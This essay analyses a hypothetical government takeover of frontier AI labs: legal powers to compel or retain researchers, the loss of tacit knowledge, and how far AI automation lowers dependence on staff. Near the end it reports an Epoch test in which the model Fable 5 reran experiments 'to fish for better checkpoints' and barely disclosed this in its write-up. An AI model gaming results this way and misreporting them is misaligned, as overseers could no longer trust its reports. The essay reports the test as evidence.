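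In *Kozminski*, the Court also described the earlier cases as allowing the government to compel "certain civic duties". Power, a Harvard law student writing for the blog OnLabor, shows that lower courts have stretched this idea to cover child-support payments, kitchen work by a man in immigration-style civil detention, and pupils' shifts in a school cafeteria in Hawaii. A government lawyer might argue that if cafeteria shifts qualify, so does work on a technology that could decide a war.

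Power thinks those courts went too far, and the Supreme Court's own reasoning supports her. In *Robertson*, the Court refused to create a general exception for public service because nobody could say where it would end. It asked instead which services people had treated as exceptional "from time immemorial", and machine learning is not one of them. The Florida road law also required only six ten-hour days a year, less than jhallard imagines researchers working in a single week, and a man could send a substitute or pay $3 instead.

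Federal employees may not strike, so if a lab became a government agency, its staff would lose their right to stop work together to bargain over its research. In 1981, President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers for striking. Individuals could still resign, but a court might treat a coordinated mass resignation as a strike, as some state courts have done with teachers. A letter like the one OpenAI's staff signed in 2023, threatening to resign, would therefore carry more risk if its signers worked for the government.

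### Whether Congress could draft people by skill

The military draft is the only exception broad enough to cover a research staff. The Army could conscript researchers and assign them to a lab. It did something like this during the Second World War, when it sent drafted men with scientific training to the Manhattan Project as part of the Special Engineer Detachment.

Current US law doesn't let the government compel researchers to work or stop them leaving. Men have to register for the draft at ages 18 to 25, but the president can't induct anyone unless Congress passes a new law. A normal draft would also miss most of the people who lead large training runs. It picks men by date of birth, starting with those who turn 20 that year, and excludes women and foreigners on temporary work visas. Most of the people who lead these runs are too old, and many of the rest are on such visas.

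Congress has drafted people by occupation before. During the Korean War, it passed a law to draft doctors and dentists, some of them in their forties. One drafted psychiatrist, Stanley Orloff, refused to say whether he had been a Communist, and the Army denied him an officer's commission. He asked the courts to release him or make him an officer. In *Orloff v. Willoughby* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted that the Army had to give a man drafted as a doctor medical work, but declined to supervise his duties beyond that. Similarly, a judge might make the Army give a drafted AI researcher AI work, but would probably not consider whether the researcher objected to it.

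The Selective Service System, which would run a draft, also keeps a standby plan for drafting medical workers. If Congress and the president activated it, about 3.4 million men and women aged 20 to 45 in more than 60 health occupations would have to register. A similar plan for AI researchers is possible in principle, but the analogy is poor in two respects. The government can find doctors through their licenses, but no license or degree identifies the people who can fix a failing training run. A medical draft also spreads the burden over millions of people, while a law aimed at a few hundred researchers, most of whom their colleagues could name, would look more like a way to win a labor dispute than a shared duty.

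Drafting civilians into civilian jobs would be harder still. Senator Warren Austin and Representative James Wadsworth proposed it in 1943, and President Roosevelt asked Congress for a national service law in January 1944 and again a year later. The House passed a version for men aged 18 to 45 early in 1945. Unions and business groups opposed it, and the Senate rejected the final compromise that April. Congress was unwilling to conscript civilian labor even with about 12 million Americans in uniform, so it would probably need a very serious crisis to do it for AI. Because the bill failed, the Supreme Court never had to decide whether such a law would be constitutional. The nearest precedents come from lower courts, which let the government assign conscientious objectors to civilian work in place of military service.

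A democracy can compel people to work and stop them leaving if its constitution and politics allow it, as Britain did in the Second World War. On 22 May 1940, as France was collapsing, Parliament took a single day to pass a law that put people's services as well as their property at the government's disposal. Ernest Bevin, the minister of labor, could then order almost anyone into a job. From March 1941, his Essential Work Orders also required workers in listed factories and mines to get an official's permission to quit, and those who were persistently absent could be taken to court. Later in the war, the orders covered roughly eight million workers.

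The orders also barred employers from dismissing workers without permission, except for serious misconduct, and required them to guarantee a weekly wage and provide decent conditions. Bevin, a former union leader, thought workers would accept compulsion only on those terms. A government that tried this with AI researchers would be restraining people who could earn several times as much elsewhere, and who did not face the threat of invasion that made compulsion tolerable in Britain.

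Those wartime powers ended long ago. Under Britain's current emergency law, ministers can't use regulations to impose military service or ban strikes. But Parliament could pass another law like the one from 1940, and the European Convention on Human Rights, which bans forced labor, exempts service demanded in an emergency that threatens the life or well-being of the community. Google DeepMind's staff in London therefore have weaker constitutional protection against compelled work than their colleagues in California, though they are unlikely to need it.

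### Contracts that keep people away from rivals

A lab that can't make people stay may still be able to discourage them from leaving. The usual tool is a non-compete clause, in which an employee promises not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce most such clauses since 1872. Since 2024, its law has also covered clauses signed in other states, so a lab can't avoid it by hiring in Texas and transferring staff to San Francisco.

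A takeover could fall under an exception to California's ban on non-competes. The state lets the buyer of a business demand them from owners who sell their shares, so that the sellers can't set up a competing business nearby. If the government bought a lab, it could ask the same of the founders. Courts look at whether the shares were a real ownership stake or just a pretext for the non-compete, and one California court enforced a non-compete against an executive who had owned 3 percent of the company. An engineer who owned 0.001 percent would have a good chance of defeating one in court. If the government seized the lab without buying it, it would presumably have no such clause to enforce.

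Congress could also override California's law, since federal law takes precedence over state law. The courts would closely examine a peacetime ban on people working in their own profession, but the Thirteenth Amendment doesn't forbid one, because a person who can't work for a rival is still free not to work at all.

British courts enforce non-competes if they are reasonable in length and scope. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of six months for some people working on Gemini and up to a year for some senior researchers, who stayed on the payroll without working. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff were contacting him in despair about the clauses. In November 2025 the British government published options for restricting or banning non-competes.

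Models go out of date so quickly that a researcher who spends a year at home before joining a rival brings much less useful knowledge. But the old lab has to pay for that year and gets no work on its own next model in return. A state lab would spend $10 million to keep five departing researchers idle for a year if each earned $2 million, which could be worth it to slow a rival.

Courts have used a similar compromise for people with rare skills since 1852. Johanna Wagner, an opera singer, had agreed to sing for three months at one London theater and nowhere else, but a rival offered her more money. In *Lumley v. Wagner*, the judge barred her from singing for the rival but admitted that he couldn't make her sing for the first theater, and she ended up singing for neither.

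California allows this kind of order too, but only during a fixed-term contract. The work must be special or "intellectual", the pay must be high enough, and the contract can't bind anyone for more than seven years. Film studios and record labels have used these rules against their stars. AI labs mostly hire people who can leave at any time, so these rules rarely apply to their researchers. A state lab could offer large bonuses for contracts of three or four years, and a judge might then stop those who signed from joining a rival before the term ended. The lab would still need researchers to agree to these contracts, and the ones it most wanted would be the hardest to persuade.

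Researchers would still have to keep a lab's secrets after leaving. Under the main federal law on trade secrets, a judge can forbid a former employee to use or reveal particular secrets, but can't ban them from taking a job just because of what they know. If a lab's methods were classified, someone who revealed them could go to prison. These duties work best for information that can be written down, such as a data recipe or the settings for a training run, and badly for tacit knowledge. A researcher who joins a rival can refuse to discuss the old lab's methods and still use their experience to tell from a loss curve that a training run is going badly.

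### Visas, export rules and exit bans

The government has much more power over foreign researchers than over citizens. To change jobs, a researcher on an H-1B visa needs the new employer to file a petition, which officials can delay or deny. If they denied petitions from rival labs and approved those from the state project, a foreign researcher would have to choose between working for the project and leaving the country. Visa pressure would therefore stop researchers from moving to American rivals, but it might drive some of them abroad, which would harm the country more.

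Threatening to deport a foreign researcher who stops working might be unlawful. In *Kozminski*, the Supreme Court suggested that threatening an immigrant with deportation could count as legal coercion, even though the same threat would not frighten a citizen. Congress's later law on forced labor also covers the abuse of legal process. An official would not risk liability under either by enforcing visa rules strictly, but might by telling a particular researcher to keep working or face deportation. The researcher would have to bring the case while trying to remain in the country.

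Export rules can restrict citizens too. In October 2022, the Commerce Department required US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world to get a license before helping certain Chinese factories develop or make advanced chips. Within days, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, who had to choose between keeping their jobs and avoiding legal risk. Gerald Yin, the founder of one of these companies, later gave up his US citizenship.

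This is probably the best existing model for stopping researchers from taking their skills abroad. The government would make it a crime to help train frontier models at certain foreign labs without a license, and wouldn't have to prevent anyone from quitting or traveling. Such a rule would be easy to defend for labs in China but hard for labs in Paris or London, where most departing Americans would rather go. It wouldn't cover foreign researchers who went home, unless they held a green card. A researcher could also follow Yin's example, but for most Americans that would be a far greater sacrifice than losing some shares.

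Stopping people at the border is a cruder method. Americans have a constitutional right to travel abroad, but it has limits. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court let the State Department revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who had announced a campaign against the agency and was exposing American agents overseas. A researcher who had only accepted a job at Mistral, the French AI company, would have a much stronger case for keeping their passport.

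Foreigners have less protection, and the US government once kept a leading scientist in the country for years. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket engineer, helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950, officials withdrew his security clearance because they suspected him of being a Communist. Until then, he had shown little sign of wanting to leave for good. When he tried to go home, officials detained him and then barred him from leaving, on the grounds that he knew too much. He taught in California under surveillance for five years. The government let him go in 1955, during talks with China over American prisoners. The secrets he knew were out of date by then, but he still had the ability to lead China's missile program, which he went on to do.

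China now limits travel by its own AI staff, according to press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported early in 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or that US authorities might detain them. The Information reported soon afterwards that some employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, had to hand over their passports. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, from leaving the country while officials reviewed the company's sale to Meta.

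Nobody outside China can tell how much these limits have achieved. DeepSeek has kept producing strong models, but it did so before the reports as well. The limits may do the most harm by deterring people they don't yet cover. A Chinese doctoral student in California who hears about the passports has a new reason not to go home. An American exit rule would likewise give foreign students a reason not to join a US lab, and current employees a reason to leave before it took effect.

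### What no power reaches

Even attendance is hard to enforce when many people refuse together. In January 1942, miners at Betteshanger colliery in Kent went on strike over pay for a difficult coal seam, although wartime rules made striking a crime. The government prosecuted about a thousand of them. The court jailed three union officials and fined the rest, but the mine stayed shut because nobody else could work it. Ministers negotiated with the union's branch secretary in prison and freed the officials after 11 days. The miners got most of what they wanted, and hardly any of them paid the fines. Britain had legal powers that a modern American government lacks, but it still couldn't use them to force the miners back to work.

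Individual researchers can resist less visibly by doing mediocre work. Employers usually dismiss people for this, but dismissal is no threat to someone who stays only because the law forbids them to leave. Dismissing poor performers would also give everyone a way out. If the lab instead kept them and cut their pay, it would have to prove that they weren't trying.

It is very hard to prove that a researcher is withholding effort, because most good experiments fail anyway. Suppose, using invented rates, that a researcher who is trying hard gets a useful result from one big experiment in ten, and one making only a token effort gets one in twenty. After 20 experiments, the first has a 12 percent chance of having no useful result and the second has a 36 percent chance. A manager who punished everyone without a result would punish about one in eight of the hard workers and miss nearly two-thirds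 of the others. To tell the two apart with reasonable confidence, the manager would need about 180 experiments from each person, and by then the lab might be several generations of models behind.

Close colleagues could tell much sooner whether a researcher was really trying, from the questions the researcher asked and the problems they noticed. But the government would need those colleagues to report on one another, and they might share the researcher's view of the takeover. Punishing failure would also teach researchers who were still making an effort to choose safe experiments with small, predictable results. Even if the government stopped anyone from leaving, it would still have to offer researchers work they wanted to do, as with the captive engine designers in Kuibyshev.

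## Whether a lab's knowledge survives the loss of its people

If a lab's researchers left after a government takeover, the government would still have everything they had stored on the lab's computers. Its usefulness would depend on whether the government wanted to run the lab's latest model, repeat the training that produced it, or train a better one. Of the three, training a better model would depend most on the researchers who had left, but no one knows exactly how much, because nobody has tried to run a frontier lab from its files alone.

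### What the government would hold the day after a walkout

With the weights, enough chips and competent engineers, the government could keep the current model running. It might also be able to remove the model's refusals without the lab's staff, though jhallard's scenario relies on them to do it. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 with a single graphics chip and less than $200. A frontier model might be harder to change without making it less capable. Nobody can reconstruct all the data and choices that produced a model from its weights.

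Code makes it easier for new staff to take over an AI lab than most other laboratories. A training program does much the same thing whoever runs it, whereas two chemists following the same recipe may get different results. With the code, settings and training data, a good team could probably repeat the last training run, though it would use a lot of compute to reproduce a model it already had. The team might also struggle with in-house tools that only the people who built them understood.

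The stored data would be less help in training a better model, because a stronger model needs harder practice problems, and someone has to write or choose them. The lab would also get less new data if customers left.

Training logs record what went wrong and how engineers responded. Meta published one in 2022 for OPT-175B, a language model about as large as GPT-3. During roughly two months of training, hardware failures led engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, and they also changed the settings partway through when the loss shot up. A newcomer could learn a lot from such a log. Records of failed experiments might be even more useful, because a new team would not have to repeat the failures. But a log usually shows only that an idea failed. Deciding whether the idea or the test was at fault often takes the judgment of the people who did the work, and they would have left.

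Design notes, research plans and old chat messages come closest to explaining why people made their choices, but they are patchy because people record the options they chose more often than the ones they rejected.

| Asset | Running the current model | Repeating its training | Building a better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Essential | Useful for checking the result | A starting point |
| Code | Some of it essential | Essential | Useful until methods change |
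| Training data | Not needed | Essential | Useful but not enough |
| Training logs | Not needed | Very useful | Useful as a record of failures |
| Documents | Useful for fixing faults | Useful | Useful for a few months |

The government could also hand these assets to a more cooperative lab. jhallard expects such a lab to know immediately how to use extra chips, but to have more trouble using improvements designed for another lab's architecture (the basic layout of its model). On this view, much of the most valuable knowledge is tacit, so the government can't seize it or pass it on. jhallard doesn't test this claim, but sociologists and economists have studied similar claims in other fields.

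### Why laser builders had to visit one another

The best-known study of tacit knowledge, *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), is about a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defense laboratory built the first one in 1968, kept it secret for two years and announced it in early 1970. Collins, a sociologist, found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their staff in 1971. He later visited the North American laboratories they had learned from.

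Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished papers and internal reports. Those who succeeded had visited a laboratory with a working laser, telephoned it or hired someone from it. But someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

Part of the trouble was that the experts didn't know which details mattered. Collins gives an example in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

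Laboratories could also make the opposite mistake. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One British laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American laboratory used aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that a conversation between the two British laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000.

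Some of the missing knowledge could have been written down, but the laboratories were competing, and several scientists admitted to holding things back. One member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article contained "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". A government that owned a lab's files would see much of what the lab had kept from its rivals, so it would start from a better position than the British laser builders. It would also have working code, whereas the laser builders had to work out where to put the capacitor.

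The laser study is more relevant to what comes after the code runs. One of the laser's developers told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how it worked. jhallard similarly describes experiments that succeed for reasons nobody in the lab can explain. Someone has to guess what to change next, and people who have watched many attempts probably guess better.

Others can sometimes work out what a lab knows for themselves, though. A British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version of the laser.

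### Nuclear weapons and the material nobody could make

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the world could lose the tacit knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons. They drew on interviews with weapons designers, mostly at the American laboratories. Designers relied on computer models that simplified the physics, and they needed judgment to know when the simplifications would mislead them. Designers acquired this judgment by working beside experienced colleagues and seeing their designs tested. If designing and testing stopped for a generation, the last people with that judgment would retire, and a later government would have to reinvent part of the work even if it had kept every document.

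Early nuclear weapons programs provide some evidence that technical knowledge is hard to transfer. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but didn't test its own copy until 1949. British scientists who had worked on the American project didn't test a bomb until 1952. However, both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, so the delays don't show how much time they spent relearning the design.

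An American experiment in the 1960s offers evidence to the contrary. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and gave them only unclassified information. Within about three years they had a credible design. They never had to build the bomb, and tacit knowledge might have mattered most at that stage. Even so, they had recovered much of what the Manhattan Project's designers had worked out, helped by knowing that a bomb was possible.

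The United States later lost the knowledge needed to make one of its nuclear weapon materials. Fogbank is the code name for a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s and then closed the production line. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the warheads, planned to make it again. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left.

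In March 2007, the agency discovered that its final batches were faulty. An emergency effort failed to solve the problem in time, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late. The problem cost an extra $69 million: about $22 million to fix Fogbank production, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant ready during the delay.

The official explanation involves more than the loss of experts. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarizes a 2009 article in a journal of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the warhead. Staff had reconstructed the process from old records, but their version produced a purer material than before, and one of the old impurities turned out to be essential. If nobody in the 1980s knew that, the retired staff couldn't have explained it. A frontier lab may well also have a few processes that work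 partly by accident.

GAO blamed management as well as lost knowledge. The National Nuclear Security Administration had allowed two years to relearn how to make Fogbank in a new plant, but the plant opened a year late. The agency also moved money away from trials at a small pilot plant. It dropped the idea of a substitute early on, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

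The agency says, in an account that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprinted, that it has made Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008. So a largely new team recovered the process about a year after discovering the fault. A frontier lab could lose its lead in that time, but its former staff would have been gone for days, rather than a decade as in the warhead program, and would still remember what they did.

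### What colleagues lose when someone disappears

The effect of a departure is hard to measure because people often leave when their work is already going badly. Economists have therefore studied sudden deaths and political dismissals, which have little to do with how productive a team was.

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They compared the scientists' co-authors at American medical schools with similar co-authors of eminent scientists who hadn't died. The bereaved co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and didn't recover. Each scientist who died had 47 such co-authors on average. If all 47 had been equally productive, science would have lost the work of two to four people in addition to the scientist's own.

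Patents show a larger effect. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) matched American tax records to patents from 1996 to 2012. Their analysis used 4,714 premature deaths, according to an early draft. Eight years after an inventor died, co-inventors earned 4 percent less than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by citations from later patents, were down 15 percent.

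The two groups disagree about why collaborators do worse after a colleague's death. Azoulay and colleagues found no clear extra loss among the star's closest and most recent collaborators. Co-authors who worked on similar ideas lost more, which suggests that losing the star's ideas hurt them more than losing the star's help. Jaravel and colleagues found that the decline came from close-knit teams, and that collaborators become more valuable to each other as they gain experience together. Life scientists run their own laboratories and can keep working after a co-author dies, whereas inventors may depend more on a particular partner. An AI lab's training team seems more like the inventors.

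Fabian Waldinger studied whether the dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany reduced the output of colleagues who had never written anything with them. From 1933, the government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome academics, including roughly 15 percent of the country's physicists, chemists and mathematicians. Waldinger found no fall in output among the colleagues who stayed in the same departments, even those in the same specialty. But in an early version of the study, losing a co-author of average quality cut a scientist's output by about an eighth in physics and a sixth in chemistry.

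In a later paper, Waldinger compared the dismissals with Allied bombing of university buildings. When a department lost a tenth of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage lasted for decades. When a department lost a tenth of its buildings, its output fell by a quarter as much and later recovered. Star scientists mattered most because they attracted other good scientists. A frontier lab depends far more on chips than German physicists did on lecture halls, so the comparison probably understates the value of the data centers a government would keep.

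Co-authors therefore suffer in all three lines of research, but there is little sign that other colleagues do. A department can still decline if it can't replace the people it lost. It is unclear who counts as a co-author in a frontier lab. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000 contributors, most of whom can't have worked together closely. If only close partners matter, a departure would mainly hurt one team of perhaps ten people.

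These studies also mostly follow the loss of one person at a time. Suppose three members of a team of ten leave, and each departure cuts the output of those who remain by 15 percent. The remaining seven would then do the work of 4.3 people, so the team would lose 57 percent of its output instead of 30 percent. This is a rough upper estimate, because the 15 percent figure describes patents eight years after a colleague's death. A team can hire replacements sooner than that, and people who leave, unlike those who die, can sometimes still answer questions.

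### How fast know-how spreads, and whom that helps

AI researchers have been quick to learn what their rivals know. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept most of the method secret. Four months later, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on many math and coding tests, and published the weights and an account of the training that any lab could read. As Schneier and Sanders point out, the best models that anyone can download are only months behind the leaders.

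This makes it hard to believe that a few people hold secrets nobody else could discover. It is weaker evidence that a lab could lose those people and stay ahead, because the leader has nobody to copy. A follower knows which approach worked, so it can skip the failures, and it can train its model partly on the leader's answers.

Know-how also moves with people. Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with a founding team from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies. By February 2025, 19 months later, its Grok 3 model ranked near the top of public comparisons. A government that had a lab's files and data centers might rebuild a team at least as quickly, if it could pay enough and skilled researchers were willing to join. But 19 months is a long time in this field, and Meta's hiring drive shows that expensive recruits don't always produce a leading model.

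The ease of hiring helps rivals too. Suppose a state lab is seven months ahead of a rival. After a walkout, it works at 70 percent of its old speed for a year while it finds replacements. It makes 8.4 months of progress while the rival makes 12, so its lead shrinks to 3.4 months. If the people who left join the rival and make it 10 percent faster, the lead shrinks to 2.2 months instead. (These speeds are invented.) In this example, the state lab loses three times as much of its lead to its own slowdown as to the help the leavers give the rival. That ratio could be different if a few of the leavers were unusually valuable.

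If the government took over every American frontier lab, domestic rivals could no longer benefit from departures, but the government would have fewer places to find experienced replacements. Secrecy would slow the flow of ideas to competitors, but also to the government's own researchers.

### What a lab could do before people leave

Los Alamos National Laboratory has spent years trying to preserve the knowledge of retiring staff. The laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026) describes a team that has recorded more than 100 videos of experts over eight years. A new AI search tool covers more than two million documents. The laboratory estimates that an organized set of materials for engineers on its newest warhead saves each of them 55 hours of searching.

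Good records can help. Staff at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which closed decades ago, documented in detail how they made thousands of plutonium cores, and Los Alamos now uses those records in its production work. The contrast with Fogbank suggests that much of what people call tacit knowledge just hasn't been written down. But Los Alamos is describing its own program, and it counts recordings and hours without showing that people do better work. One of its physicists says that newcomers to weapons design still need five to ten years to become truly productive.

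Written reports can pass on more of a lab's know-how without becoming much longer. For about 20 years, Western physicists failed to match Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, found that personal contact was important in their eventual success, but that a small addition to written reports would also have helped. For an AI lab, that might mean recording how many attempts an experiment took, what nearly ruined it and which settings the team did not check.

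Labs have a reason not to write more, however, because the notes can take more time than they save. Suppose 100 researchers each spend 5 percent of their time on notes for a successor, or five years of work annually, and the notes save each replacement three months. The time saved equals the time spent if 20 people leave in a year. At the ordinary rate of 11 to 20 percent, the notes save no more time than they take. If a third of the researchers left, as the startup sales suggest, the notes would save more than eight years of work. But a lab would need to start writing before it knew a takeover was coming, and researchers who opposed the takeover would have little enthusiasm for the task.

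Recording people as they work takes less of their time than interviewing them when they retire. Labs already keep code changes, messages and experiment results, and they could also record engineers talking through a failing run while they fix it. The recordings would capture hesitations and discarded guesses that an interview misses. They would also feel like surveillance, which might give some engineers another reason to leave.

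A departing employee probably passes on the most knowledge by working beside a successor for a while, because the successor can make mistakes while someone is there to notice them. But American employees customarily give only two weeks' notice, and in a walkout they give none. The government could make part of a buyout payment depend on a three-month handover. People leaving for money or family reasons might well accept, while those leaving in protest might refuse.

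Paid consulting requires less commitment from former researchers. Of the 12 main transfers of knowledge in Collins's laser study, only four involved someone moving to another laboratory for a long period. The others relied on visits and telephone calls, often several, as the learners failed and asked for help again. A government could pay 20 former researchers $1 million each to advise the lab one day a week, and the $20 million would be trivial compared with the cost of compute. Their advice would be most useful in the first few months, before the lab's methods changed. It would be easiest to get from people who had retired or moved to a university, because a rival lab would be very unlikely to let its new staff advise their former lab.

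## Whether departures matter less once AI does the research

Handovers and paid advisers could help a state lab replace researchers who left, but the lab would need fewer replacements if AI did more of the research. The leading labs are all trying to automate their own work. If they succeed, a government might be able to take over a lab without caring much who resigned. But people still decide what to work on and which results to believe. A lab may come to depend even more on the few people who make these decisions before it can do without them.

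### The case for waiting

In jhallard's scenario, a takeover ruins the lab, but jhallard also explains why a later takeover might not. As AI improves, a lab needs fewer people in support, operations and finance, then fewer software engineers, and eventually perhaps fewer researchers. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers "breaks when you squeeze it", but one that depends on 15 executives and a largely automated research process would be more like a defense contractor, and Washington has managed those for decades. Officials would also find 15 executives much easier to pressure than hundreds of researchers.

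The government might therefore do best to leave the labs alone for now. jhallard calls this "nationalization by patience" and thinks it may be the most likely outcome in the long run. The wait may be short. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, frontier companies expect to take people out of AI research altogether between 2027 and 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a more modest goal, an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision by March 2028.

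For this plan to work, AI has to replace the people whose departure would stop the lab. Making those people faster is not enough.

### What AI does at the labs now

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has made the most extensive outside study of how much AI speeds up a lab. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving on an index that combines many benchmarks.

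Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other developers' models. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers.

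Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up. If AI makes researchers faster, the company has a reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and some of the speed-up then comes from the compute. The split between AI and compute matters less for a takeover than it might seem, because a government could seize both. The government would need to know how fast the lab would move without its researchers, which METR's study doesn't measure because the researchers were still working at the lab it studied.

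OpenAI measured that its research organization used 3.1 working days of AI agent time for every day of human work in mid-August. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the ratio had risen to 5.7 by OpenAI's follow-up report on 18 November.

In the November report, the agents independently completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They did best at checking training runs, where they succeeded 79 percent of the time, but they failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

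The result for training runs is surprising, because experienced engineers seem to rely heavily on tacit knowledge when they watch a loss curve. Agents may already be able to do much of this monitoring. But noticing an odd curve is easier than deciding whether to throw away two days of training, and it isn't clear how many of the checks involved such a decision.

Researchers also now get from agents some of the help they used to get from colleagues. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions. After a walkout, new staff at a state lab could ask many of their questions to an agent with access to the lab's code.

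Over six months, however, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was a tiny part of what the agents produced. People set the priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a model.

Pistillo and colleagues find the same pattern across the industry. They call the transfer of research from people to AI a "handoff" and divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. The first part is nearly complete. Claude writes more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers directing and reviewing the code instead of typing it.

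AI does most of the reviewing too. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people look at about 50 of them.

People have handed over decisions to AI less than any other part of research. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research, up from less than 1 percent in February. That means Claude does most of a task from a general request, while people supervise it, correct it and approve the result. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any category Anthropic measured. The 26 percent estimate does not measure the share of researchers Anthropic could do without.

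### What happened when agents worked alone

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI could carry out a research project without people. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how the group asked two models to invent a new way of training an AI system. The target was a method, from a recent paper neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had to do the whole project, from thinking of ideas to analyzing the results, with 3,000 hours on an AI chip and no internet access.

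On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. Its version made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent after adjusting for that. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it barely mentioned them in the final write-up. A state lab that relied on agents would therefore need people who could tell a real result from a lucky one, and those people might be the ones who had just resigned.

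Two newer models didn't fully match the paper's result, even though the paper was probably in their training data. Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch gave it the text. This suggests that a government with a lab's documents and AI might still need the documents' authors.

The test covers one invention and a modest amount of compute, so it is weak evidence about what thousands of agents could do together. In September, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. But a computer can check a proof line by line, while checking a new training method takes expensive experiments with noisy results, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

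METR's and Epoch's findings are compatible. AI can double a lab's speed when researchers choose the experiments and catch the mistakes, and still do poorly when nobody does.

### A simple model of the loss

Suppose the speed at which a lab improves its models depends on the number of its human researchers, H, raised to a power a:

output = constant × H^a

Suppose a lab's research output equals a constant times the number of researchers raised to the power a. The constant covers everything else, including compute and AI, and stays the same when people leave. If a is 1, losing 30 percent of the researchers cuts output to 70 percent of its old level. The smaller a is, the less each departure matters. If a is 0.5, the same loss cuts output to 0.7^0.5, or 84 percent of its old level. If a is 0.1, output falls to 96.5 percent.

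| Researchers who leave | Output lost if a = 0.5 | Output lost if a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 16% | 3.5% |
| 60% | 37% | 9% |

If a is 0.5, a year with 30 percent fewer researchers would leave the lab about two months behind where it would otherwise have been. If a is 0.1, it would be about two weeks behind. A delay of the same length now puts a lab further behind its rivals than it used to. If every leading lab now makes two years of progress in one, losing two months sets a lab back as far as losing four months once did.

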